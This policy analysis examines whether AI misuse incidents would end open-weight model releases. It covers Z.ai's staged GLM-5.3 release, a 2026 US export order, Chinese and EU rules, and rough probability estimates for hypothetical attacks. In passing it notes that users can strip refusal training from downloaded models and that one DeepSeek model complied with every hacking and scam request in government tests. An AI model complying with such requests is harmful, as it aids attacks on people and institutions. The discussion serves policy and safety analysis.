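None of the three documents requires a developer to halt its next release after a serious misuse incident. Meta promises only to update a model's published risk report if the model is involved in a "major incident". The update could raise the model's risk rating, but Meta would still have to decide how to respond. Meta also considers reported incidents with comparable models when it estimates the risk that remains after safeguards.

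Misuse could also influence the other two schemes. Thinking Machines' monitored stage is partly meant to show how people abuse a model before the company removes the controls. Under Tse and colleagues' framework, a damaging attack could show that society is less resilient than the developer had assumed, which would be a reason to treat the next model as riskier. In both cases, the developer itself would have to draw that conclusion. DeepSeek's December conditions also depend on how a new model's abilities compare with those of other models.

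Developers have good reason to prefer tests, because they can run them before releasing the weights and don't need investigators to work out which model a criminal used. But Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian members of parliament in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Real misuse can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for.

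Another problem with rules about marginal risk is that an incident may not change what they allow. Suppose criminals cause a disaster with a downloadable model, and another developer is about to publish an equally capable one. That developer can argue that its model adds no risk, since the criminals already have the first one. It could make the same argument if the first model had done no harm. To stop after the disaster, the developer would have to decide that the existing level of risk was too high.

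### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 is the clearest example of a leading open-weight developer holding back weights for safety reasons. Z.ai trained the model to find software flaws, but its ability to exploit them improved more than the company intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced the model and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after security assessments and safeguard work. Selected partners would get the model first. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that only verified users would have access to its most sensitive hacking functions. They quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. Concordia later wrote its framework with Z.ai,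 so it is not an independent observer.

Z.ai attributed the delay to the model's abilities and did not cite an incident. Axios noted that, in the same week, researchers had reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government by open-source AI agents.

During the delay, security partners tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, and Z.ai then widened access through its API. It also published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version, before those of the main model. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to Z.ai's launch page in a post warning that open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills would probably make attacks considerably worse.

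Z.ai published the main model's weights on 25 August, three days early, according to *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method*, an article by the Italian IT company noze. Users had downloaded them about 94,000 times by 2 September. Hugging Face's page for the model later showed more than 442,000 downloads. That figure includes repeat downloads, but there were still too many copies to recall. Volunteers had also produced compressed versions that could run on cheaper hardware.

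The delay gave Z.ai's partners a short head start and gave the company time to strengthen its safeguards. However, Baptista and Chen describe three protections, and two of them, screening requests and monitoring the model's work, run on Z.ai's servers. The third was training the model to refuse malicious tasks, and users can undo that training. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights. The limit on sensitive functions therefore became much weaker once anyone could download the model.

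Z.ai also announced a publication date before the assessments were complete. This was sensible if Z.ai already expected the model to pass, but it makes the delay look more like a scheduled wait than a test the model could fail. None of these accounts mentions a result that would have made Z.ai keep the weights private. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

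Tse and colleagues present the GLM-5.3 release as an example of staged access, which they recommend for yellow models. But the last stage was unrestricted download, which their scheme reserves for green models, whose risk must remain acceptable even for copies without safeguards. Anthropic's tests and the later attacks on South Korean banks make it doubtful that GLM-5.3 met that standard.

#### A licence with one condition

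The licence for GLM-5.3 lets almost anyone use, modify and sell the model. But companies that sell access to models and have, with their affiliates, more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months must pass a Z.ai security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. GLM-5.3 Flash has the standard MIT licence, which has no such condition.

A review could improve safety by making a large host monitor its users. But large cloud companies are already among the hosts best able to do this, and a criminal with a private copy can ignore the licence. The cloud companies could also take customers from Z.ai by selling access to its model, so the condition may serve to protect Z.ai's business as well as safety. Its wording doesn't show which mattered more to Z.ai.

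### What a developer gains and loses by stopping

Whether a developer stops releasing weights after an incident depends partly on how much it gains from releasing them. Suppose one company expects to earn $50 million a year more by publishing its weights than by keeping them private, and another expects to earn $5 million more. An incident then adds $20 million a year to each company's expected cost of open release, through lawsuits, lost customers and trouble with officials. On these invented figures, the first company would keep releasing weights and the second would stop.

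The cost of lawsuits is especially hard to predict. Tse and colleagues say it is still unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to do harm. A licence can disclaim liability towards the people who accept it, but the victim of an attack usually hasn't accepted it. One successful lawsuit could change every developer's estimate, as could the liability bills that some legislators have proposed.

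An incident could damage an open developer's reputation for longer than a closed provider's, because an open developer cannot withdraw the model the attackers used. But people may blame the hacker or the hacking program and never ask which model was behind it.

Customers may give a developer reasons both to keep releasing weights and to stop. Some choose an open-weight model because they can run it themselves and keep it if the developer changes its plans. If Z.ai closed its models, those customers could move to Moonshot or Mistral. But banks and government departments might avoid a supplier whose model had been used in a well-known attack.

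Open weights also limit what a developer can charge, because other companies can host the same model. Björkegren cites two studies that found open models cost 70 to 90 per cent less to use than closed models of similar ability. Low prices help a new developer attract users, but they give it a reason to stop releasing weights once people would pay more for its product. Z.ai already sells subscriptions and API access to GLM-5.3, so it would still have a business without open weights.

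Thinking Machines has a different incentive. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company focuses on letting customers adapt models and sells a service for this called Tinker. Publishing weights brings attention to Tinker. But customers can also use Tinker to adapt a model without receiving its weights, and Thinking Machines says this keeps most of the benefits of openness. The company could therefore withhold a future model's weights and lose less than a developer without such a service.

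Thinking Machines also benefits from other developers' open releases. It used data generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of Inkling's training. If those developers all stopped releasing weights, Thinking Machines would have fewer competitors but would also lose a source of training data.

A government can pressure a developer in its own country to stop releasing weights without passing a law, for example by questioning executives or giving contracts to someone else. A single senator sent the letter about Gemma, and Google acted within about two days. But Google gave up very little, and a company would resist much harder if officials wanted it to abandon its main product. Officials may also want more openness, as when Meta's models became useful to American defence agencies.

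The strongest argument against stopping is that a rival will continue. Zhang notes that competition between companies and countries discourages any one developer from holding back. If Moonshot stopped alone, it would lose users immediately but do little to limit what criminals could download. It would, however, avoid blame for the next attack even if the attack still happened, so stopping alone may protect a developer much more than it protects the public.

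This makes a joint halt more attractive to a developer worried about safety, because stopping would achieve more if its rivals stopped too. It also makes a developer's promise to stop less credible if the developer hasn't said what it would do if a rival continued.

### Reason or excuse?

OpenAI's early history shows how safety and profit can both give a developer reason to withhold weights. The company published the weights of its first GPT model, then released GPT-2 in stages over fears of misuse. It kept GPT-3 and its later main models closed. Björkegren notes that some observers linked the new secrecy to the arrival of models that could make money.

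The timing of OpenAI's move away from open weights fits both a safety motive and a commercial one, because the same improvement can make a model more dangerous and more valuable. Its later release of gpt-oss shows that it did not object to open weights in every case. But gpt-oss was weaker than OpenAI's best closed models, so releasing it was safer and put less revenue at risk than releasing those models would have.

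If a developer stopped releasing weights after an incident, its earlier plans would help show whether the incident was the cause. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that speculation was growing that Meta might abandon open releases. Meta was then planning to publish versions of its new models, but it wanted to keep some parts proprietary and to check that the models would not create new levels of risk. If Meta stopped next year and blamed an attack, outsiders would have good reason to ask whether it had already been moving toward closed models.

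The range of models a developer withholds would also help show why it stopped releasing weights. An attack showing that its strongest model was dangerous would justify withholding models with similar abilities, but would not explain why the developer also stopped publishing small translation models.

A company that withholds weights for genuine safety reasons should be willing to make some sacrifices. It could limit the model's dangerous abilities in its own paid service, let outside researchers examine the model, and publish test results for a version without safeguards. Selling the same abilities to anyone who paid would make its explanation less convincing, but would not alone prove bad faith, since a provider can monitor paying customers and cut them off.

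The developer should also be able to say what would make it release weights again. When Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice, it gave a condition for doing so, and it later published a model with more limited voice options. Its safety explanation is fairly believable as a result. A company that closed its models indefinitely, without naming the danger or any way to reduce it, would be much harder to believe.

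A company that wants to stop releasing weights may hesitate because it has promised openness to its users and staff. An attack could give it an excuse to break that promise with less criticism, perhaps a year earlier than it otherwise would have. The attack would then be a trigger incident even if the company's main motive was profit.

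## What would make a government restrict open weights, and could it?

In June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic a letter, and within hours two of the strongest closed models were offline worldwide. Officials had a demonstration that someone could get around a model's safeguards, but could not point to a victim. A government can't take an open-weight model offline once people have downloaded it, but it can stop developers in its own country from publishing the next one. China has the most power to do this because four of the leading open developers are based there.

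No government appears to have restricted open weights because of misuse. American officials have objected to Chinese open models mainly because they believe Moonshot copied American technology and don't want American companies to depend on China. The European Union can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, but does not seem to have done so with an open one. China has drafted export controls that would treat open releases leniently.

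### How fast a state can stop a closed model

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It was an "is informed" letter, which requires a company to get an export licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Officials had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips to particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

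The two sides disagreed about the evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the technique made a cyber weapon usable.

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether someone who types a question and reads the answer has received an export, since the model never leaves the company's servers. A customer sued on 23 June. The department ended the order a week later,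 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

The order lasted only 18 days, but its effects lasted longer. Anthropic agreed to let federal officials test its frontier models before release, as Bove reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). On 26 June, another American developer limited a new model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials could put similar pressure on Amazon or Meta before those companies published weights, whether or not a court would uphold a formal order.

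Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that an export control works only on something that exists in one place. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the letter and advertised that any business could download it and run it anywhere. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) presents this as a response to the order, but Z.ai must have had the model almost ready, so the order probably affected the advertising more than the release.

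### What evidence did Washington ask for?

The US government gave its fullest answer in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications and the internet, recommended monitoring for risks but not restricting the open models then available (NTIA, 2024). It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future.

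NTIA's *Recommendations* proposes a procedure for deciding later whether to restrict open weights. For each risk, officials would choose measurable warning signs, set a threshold for each sign and decide in advance which responses to consider if a model crossed it. They would restrict weights only if the marginal risk substantially outweighed the marginal benefit. They would also consider whether another measure would work better, such as controlling the physical materials a weapon requires.

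NTIA treats closed models as an early warning. It uses the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it. Restrictions work best during that time. AISI estimates that the gap for hacking is 4 to 7 months, which is plenty of time for the Commerce Department to send a letter but probably too little for Congress to pass a law.

An attack with an open-weight model would show that this time had already passed for the ability involved, but it could still justify restricting stronger models. NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to support restrictions might appear only after models with the dangerous abilities existed.

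President Trump revoked the executive order behind this advice in January 2025, and the government does not appear to have published thresholds. CAISI now supplies many of the measurements that NTIA wanted. But without thresholds, an official cannot tell from CAISI's score for GLM-5.3 whether the model was too dangerous to publish, and a government that had to decide after an attack would be choosing its standard under pressure.

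### The dispute over Kimi K3

The Trump administration's attempts to limit open models have targeted Chinese ones. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four ideas from 2025. The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to them, and circulated draft rules against Chinese open models under its supply-chain powers. Security agencies considered warning American companies against using these models. The White House considered requiring companies that hosted them to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for any breach.

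Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. In June 2026 a panel from several agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July revived proposals to restrict open weights within days. The model was cheap and nearly as good as the best American ones, and some of the officials who had resisted restrictions had left. Fears about hacking added to the pressure, though nobody had reported a serious attack using Kimi K3.

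Later that month the White House defended open models, but Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for such conduct, as Axios reports in *White House draws new AI line on China*. Moonshot denied copying. Lambert thought Fable 5, the model Moonshot had allegedly copied, came out too late to have influenced Kimi K3 much.

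This dispute was about intellectual property, which a developer can steal without anyone misusing the resulting model. The security evidence from that week would not have made a strong case for a ban, because a joint British and American evaluation found that Kimi K3 was much worse at hacking than other frontier models.

In August the White House agreed on a voluntary framework under which companies can submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the framework leaves out open models and is not meant to restrict them after release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear, among other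 things, which models it covered.

By 20 November the administration was considering a milder measure that would require American companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. According to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. Officials had still not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies over their open models, though the government keeps DeepSeek out of federal civilian procurement.

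The administration has been more willing to restrict chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also adds licence requirements for five countries, including Thailand, where Kratsios says Moonshot used advanced chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would help protect America's lead in AI. The rule doesn't mention weights, but if it works, the next Chinese open-weight model will be weaker or arrive later.

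If someone used a Chinese model in a serious attack on American targets, supporters of restrictions could point to a victim, which they have not been able to do so far. Officials have already drafted several remedies. The same attack with Amazon's Ergo would be harder to use as an argument for them, because most apply only to foreign companies.

### What could American law reach?

| Power | What the government could do | Main weakness against open weights |
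|---|---|---|
| Export licence letter | Order an American developer not to release a model to foreigners | Export rules exempt published software |
| Entity List | Cut a foreign developer off from American chips and other exports | Americans can still download its models |
| Supply-chain rules | Bar American companies from hosting or using certain foreign models | They cover only technology linked to foreign adversaries |
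| Emergency sanctions | Forbid dealings with a foreign developer | The law protects "informational materials" |
| Procurement rules | Keep a model out of government systems | Private users are unaffected |

An Entity List designation directly restricts what a Chinese developer can buy. Axios describes it as a way to cut off American access to the developer's models, but Z.ai's experience suggests that it doesn't. The Commerce Department listed the company, then called Zhipu, in January 2025, yet Hugging Face could still use its GLM-5.2 model to analyse the July 2026 break-in. A listing may still make large American companies nervous.

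The supply-chain rules would do more. The Commerce Department used them in June 2024 to ban products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, because Russian law could force it to help the intelligence services. The department did not need to show that Kaspersky's software had harmed anyone, so it might not need an incident to act against Moonshot. But the department couldn't use these rules against Amazon, and probably not against Mistral.

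The exemption for published software would better protect an American developer. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the first rule to control the export of model weights. That rule also exempted publicly released weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

The Commerce Department could narrow the exemption, as it did in 2020 for ready-to-print gun files. Unpublished weights are also the clearest example of a "technology" under export law, according to Rozenshtein, so an order issued before publication would have a stronger legal basis than the June order about access to a running model.

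#### Are weights speech?

Any American ban on publication would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. A federal appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are long lists of numbers that people can't read the way they read source code, so a court might treat them differently. Harvard Law Review notes that the exemptions in export and sanctions law also reflect the value of free access to information.

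A government might be able to ban open weights even if they were protected as speech. Courts sometimes allow restrictions on speech if the government has a strong enough reason and restricts no more than it has to. An incident would help the government show such a reason if investigators could establish the model's role. But if the attack used one model's hacking skills, a ban on all large models could still be broader than a court would accept. The order would also need a legal basis, however serious the harm, as the Treasury found with Tornado Cash.

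### What Congress is considering

Of the proposals, a draft bill by three senators could affect open weights most. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. The developer could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*).

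The senators had not published any text by mid-September, so the definition of "most advanced" was still open. If it covered only the few best models at any time, open-weight models would usually be exempt because they trail the closed ones. A fixed standard of ability would apply to them a few months after the first closed model reached it. The power to block a release would have little effect on a developer in Beijing, except perhaps by keeping its model off American hosting services.

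*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks had stalled and that the committee would not act before the November election. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the committee, said any committee vote would have to come after the election, in the last weeks of the outgoing Congress. Senators had not reached an agreement more than two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, although the party responsible had admitted to it.

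A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would instead make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Congress does not appear to have voted on it.

Liability could end open releases without a ban. A closed provider can reduce its legal risk by monitoring customers, but the publisher of an open-weight model might be liable for harm done by users it cannot monitor. That risk would depend largely on whether courts held the original developer responsible for modified copies. Foreign developers with no American offices or assets would face less risk, so liability might deter Amazon more than Moonshot. The AI Kill Switch Act would not affect open weights, according to its sponsor.

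### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving regulators direct power over general-purpose models. It requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess the risks, test how the model behaves under attack and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

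The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself, and independent scientists can send it a formal alert. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. Article 93 also allows the Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

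None of this requires an incident, but an incident would make it easier. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a death, serious damage to property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An attack that killed hospital patients would qualify and could justify a formal evaluation of the model. The break-ins of autumn 2026 would be harder to fit into the definition, because most of them exposed data rather than causing these harms.

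The reporting system works less well for open weights. Developers must report the incidents they know about, but Mistral would not normally know what someone had done with a private copy of its model. The Commission would be more likely to learn of an attack involving such a copy from police or the press.

A recall also couldn't reach copies on people's own computers. For AI systems, the Act defines recall as getting them back from users, taking them out of service or disabling them, and a developer can't do any of these to a downloaded copy. The Commission could make Mistral take down its official download page and cancel its next release. Against DeepSeek it would have to rely on fines and on the company's wish to do business in Europe. When Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, the app disappeared from Italian app stores,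 but people could still download the weights.

A person who modifies a model usually doesn't take on the developer's full duties. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest treating the modifier as a new provider only if the extra training takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, and removing safeguards takes far less.

#### The ban on nudification apps

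In early January 2026, users of the social network X were using Grok, xAI's closed model, to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. European lawmakers responded by banning nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They added the ban to the Digital Omnibus, a package of AI Act amendments that the Commission had proposed two months earlier. The package came into force on 27 July, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

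This is the clearest European example of an AI scandal leading to a ban. The ban became law in less than seven months, partly because lawmakers were already considering a suitable bill. But it covers a use, whether the app runs on a closed or an open model. Developers can still publish the weights of general image models, even though offenders modify such models to make the same pictures.

Banning a use makes sense when nearly everyone agrees that the use is wrong. Regulators can remove an app or fine its maker without taking a model away from designers and researchers. A ban helps less against an offender working alone with a private copy, who was probably breaking the law already. Lawmakers might also respond to AI-assisted hacking by banning uses, but hacking is already a crime, so they would have fewer new uses to prohibit and might consider restricting the models sooner.

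### China's unusual position

China already reviews AI services before the public can use them. Developers must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which can fine, suspend or blacklist them. Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 registered models by the end of 2025. Much of the review concerns political content. The rules cover services offered to the public in China, so they were not designed to control weights that a company publishes for the rest of the world.

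China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 16 October 2026 that could fill that gap. The draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some kinds of models, agents and computing clusters. It exempts technology that is already public through open releases or research papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Foreigners could still use restricted models through Chinese websites and APIs. The ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain free to export.

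If officials had granted the licence as readily as the draft suggests, it would not have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. But the draft would let officials decide on new releases, so after an incident they could delay licences or attach conditions without a new law. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters already have to register the listed technologies in advance, and will until a final list takes effect.

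China's official safety guidance is also cautious about open models. Version 2.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, warns that faults in an open model can spread to everything built on it, and that criminals can use such models to train malicious ones. The guidance is not binding, and it encourages open-source development as well.

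Beijing was considering export limits on open models well before the attacks on South Korean banks. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) described reports of such plans and predicted that frequent releases of very capable open models would soon end. Uren reasoned that a government so concerned with control would not let companies hand powerful hacking tools to everyone. Four months later, the prediction has not come true yet: China's draft favours open releases, and Chinese developers are still publishing strong models.

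#### Would harm inside China matter more?

An attack that shut Chinese hospitals or emptied bank accounts would probably lead the Chinese government to restrict open weights, because it would threaten public order, which the authorities treat as their own responsibility. They could act through the cyberspace administration within days, and no independent court would be likely to stop them. They could remove models from Chinese download sites and block foreign download sites.

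Most victims of the known attacks were foreign, and researchers think some of the attacks served Chinese intelligence. A government that benefits from such attacks has less reason to prevent them. Beijing is not known to have restricted the DeepSeek and Z.ai models used in the South Korean break-ins.

Harm abroad could still matter if it had serious consequences for China. China promotes AI as a public good for all countries, and its open models are the best evidence that it means this. A disaster in a friendly country would make that claim less credible, and one in the United States could bring the sanctions that Bessent has threatened. However, the argument about domestic harm is largely a judgement about Chinese politics, because nobody has publicly linked a major attack inside China to an open-weight model.

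### Companies that depend on open models

Any government that restricts open models has to consider the people who already use them. In October, the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends requests to many models, were Chinese. Graylin and Rosenwasser put Chinese open-weight models at about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026, up from less than 2 per cent in late 2024. These figures probably overstate the Chinese share of American business use, because OpenRouter's customers can easily switch to whichever model is cheapest.

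Some organizations do depend on Chinese open models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, the programming company Anysphere built one of its models on Kimi, and the delivery company DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi. Two House committee chairmen are investigating such use. Reuters' owner also uses a retrained Qwen model, and a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

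These companies would have to change suppliers if the government barred Chinese models, and Axios describes the American alternatives as limited. Ergo has improved the choice since then. Switching to Ergo would be easier than giving up open models altogether, so businesses would resist a ban on Chinese weights less than a ban on all open weights.

Even if businesses obeyed a ban, it would add little safety because, as Amodei argued, criminals could still download the same models from sites outside American control.

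### Restrict Chinese models, or test every model?

Misuse is only part of the case for restriction. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written by a former leader of AI diplomacy at the State Department, argues that Chinese models threaten the people who use them for ordinary work. In CAISI's tests, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Running the model on an American computer keeps data out of China, but the model may still repeat the Chinese government's version of history. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with serious security flaws when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive subject.

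The article argues against an immediate ban, which could not recall downloaded weights and would look arbitrary without published evidence. It recommends that CAISI and allied governments promptly test Chinese models, and estimates that a robust testing programme would cost $60 million a year. NIST would turn the results into voluntary standards, which could later become conditions of government contracts. The Commerce Department could then use its supply-chain powers to stop American companies from hosting models that did not meet the standards. The article also proposes that the United States cut Chinese developers off from chips and punish improper distillation. It argues that labels such as those the administration considered in November would mean little unless the public also had sound test results.

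Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* argues that models from every country should face the same tests, and that singling out Chinese ones uses safety as a cover for protectionism. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, would have to pass assessments for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control before it could enter the American market. Regulators could withdraw it if later tests found a problem. A company that thought a rival had copied its technology could complain to the US International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing products out of the country.

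The article adds that Beijing could hardly object to testing, since it screens models before they reach the Chinese public. A neutral international agency whose results every government accepted would be better, according to the article.

Both articles recommend more testing but disagree mainly over whether Chinese origin is a danger in itself. It may be a danger when the concern is propaganda or hidden flaws in code. It matters much less for misuse, because a criminal can remove the safeguards from Ergo or Mistral Large 4 as well as from Kimi. An attack using any of these models would therefore be a better argument for testing models regardless of origin than for banning Chinese ones, but an American government might still choose the ban if the model used was Chinese.

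Most of the benefit of neutral testing for open-weight models would have to come from tests before the first release, because withdrawing a model from the market would leave private copies in use. To test Chinese models that early, an American regulator would need cooperation from the developer or the Chinese government.

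## Which kind of incident would be most likely to end open releases?

A deadly biological attack, if it happened, would probably be more likely than any other incident to make a government stop open releases. But such attacks are rare, so a cyberattack that shut hospitals or cut off power for a long time could be the more likely cause overall. Fraud and political deepfakes are much less likely to end open releases because governments have easier ways to respond to them.

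Open releases could also end without any incident. Developers and governments have already delayed or restricted models because of test results, before anyone had done serious harm with them.

### Four hypothetical incidents

The ratings below assume that the culprits used an open-weight model in every case. The "but for" column rates how convincingly investigators could argue that the harm depended on the open weights.

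| Incident | Severity | Chance of identifying the model | "But for" case | Clarity of the victims | Narrower remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long outage of hospitals or power | High | Fairly low | Moderate | High | Yes, better-protected systems |
| Biological attack with deaths | Very high | Moderate | Strong if the attacker had no training | High | Partial, controls on materials |
| Fraud wave costing billions | High in total | Low | Weak | Low | Yes, checks on payments |
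| Political deepfake scandal | Usually low | Fairly low | Weak | High | Yes, bans on deceptive fakes |

An outage would be severe because patients could die and everyone in the area would notice. Its effect on daily life would probably matter more than the attackers' skill. In 2021, a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States, led to shortages and panic buying, and the White House got involved. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, contrasts this with a 2015 attack that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians. That attack was more sophisticated, but the outage lasted only a few hours and made little impression outside the security community.

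Investigators would have trouble identifying the model behind an outage, because the most likely attackers are states and ransomware gangs, which have good reason to run a model privately. A state also has skilled hackers who might have caused the outage without a model. Governments could respond by repairing and isolating the affected systems. If a foreign state was responsible, the public might be angry at that state rather than at AI.

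Even a few deaths from a biological attack would cause widespread fear, because nobody would know whether more were coming. If someone sent anthrax by post to a few victims, police might find the culprit and a laptop with the AI model on it. A pandemic would be much harder to trace. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a pathogen might show no sign that AI had helped to design it. So a larger attack could be less likely to lead investigators to a model.

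The "but for" case would be strong if the attacker had no training, and some experts expect AI to make a large difference. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI reached certain levels, such as matching expert teams on a virology test. On those figures, 80 per cent of such epidemics would not have happened without AI (1.2 ÷ 1.5). But that share covers all AI, and some of the attackers might have managed with a closed model.

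After a biological attack, governments could tighten controls on pathogens and on companies that make DNA to order, but they might not trust those controls to prevent a second attack.

A fraud wave would be thousands of separate thefts. Each victim would only see a message or hear a voice, and the criminals could have used many different models or forced people to do the work instead. Banks could delay suspicious payments and police could raid scam centres without anyone having to stop publishing weights.

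A political deepfake would have an obvious victim, who might have the power to change the law. One senator's complaint led Google to remove Gemma from one of its websites. But ending frontier releases would be a poor remedy, because someone could make the same fake with a small image model or a closed one. Legislators could instead ban deceptive fakes in the period before an election. They would also struggle to show that a fake had changed an election's result.

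### An illustrative calculation

A rough calculation with invented inputs shows how these ratings combine. Once an incident has happened, investigators must identify the open-weight model, officials must accept that its openness was decisive, and the authorities must then stop releases. Each figure is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones have, so their product is the chance that the incident ends open releases.

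| Incident | Model identified | Openness accepted as decisive | Authorities stop releases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 21% |
| Outage | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.4% |
| Deepfake scandal | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6% |
| Fraud wave | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2% |

By these estimates, the biological attack is almost nine times as likely as the outage to end open releases. Much of the difference comes from assuming that authorities would be three times as likely to act after the attack, even if they were equally sure of the model's role in each incident.

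Other assumptions reverse the order. If amateurs caused the outage and police found logs on their computers, the inputs could become 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4, giving a result of 19.6 per cent. If the biological attack was a pandemic of uncertain origin, the chance of identifying the model might be only 0.1, and the result for the attack would fall to 4.2 per cent.

Officials might also stop releases on suspicion alone. If they did so in a tenth of the cases where nobody identified the model, the chance that the outage would end open releases would rise from 2.4 to 9.4 per cent, and the chance for the biological attack would rise from 21 to 26 per cent. The increase is larger for the outage because investigators are less likely to identify the model.

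The ranking also changes once the calculation includes the chance that each incident occurs. The figures for a two-year period below are invented too.

| Incident | Chance that it occurs | Chance that it then ends open releases | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | 20% | 2.4% | 0.48% |
| Deepfake scandal | 50% | 0.6% | 0.30% |
| Biological attack | 1% | 21% | 0.21% |
| Fraud wave | 80% | 0.2% | 0.16% |

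The outage now ranks first, and the biological attack has fallen below even the deepfake scandal. The biological attack would rank first again if its chance of occurring were above about 2.3 per cent, but nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to say whether it is.

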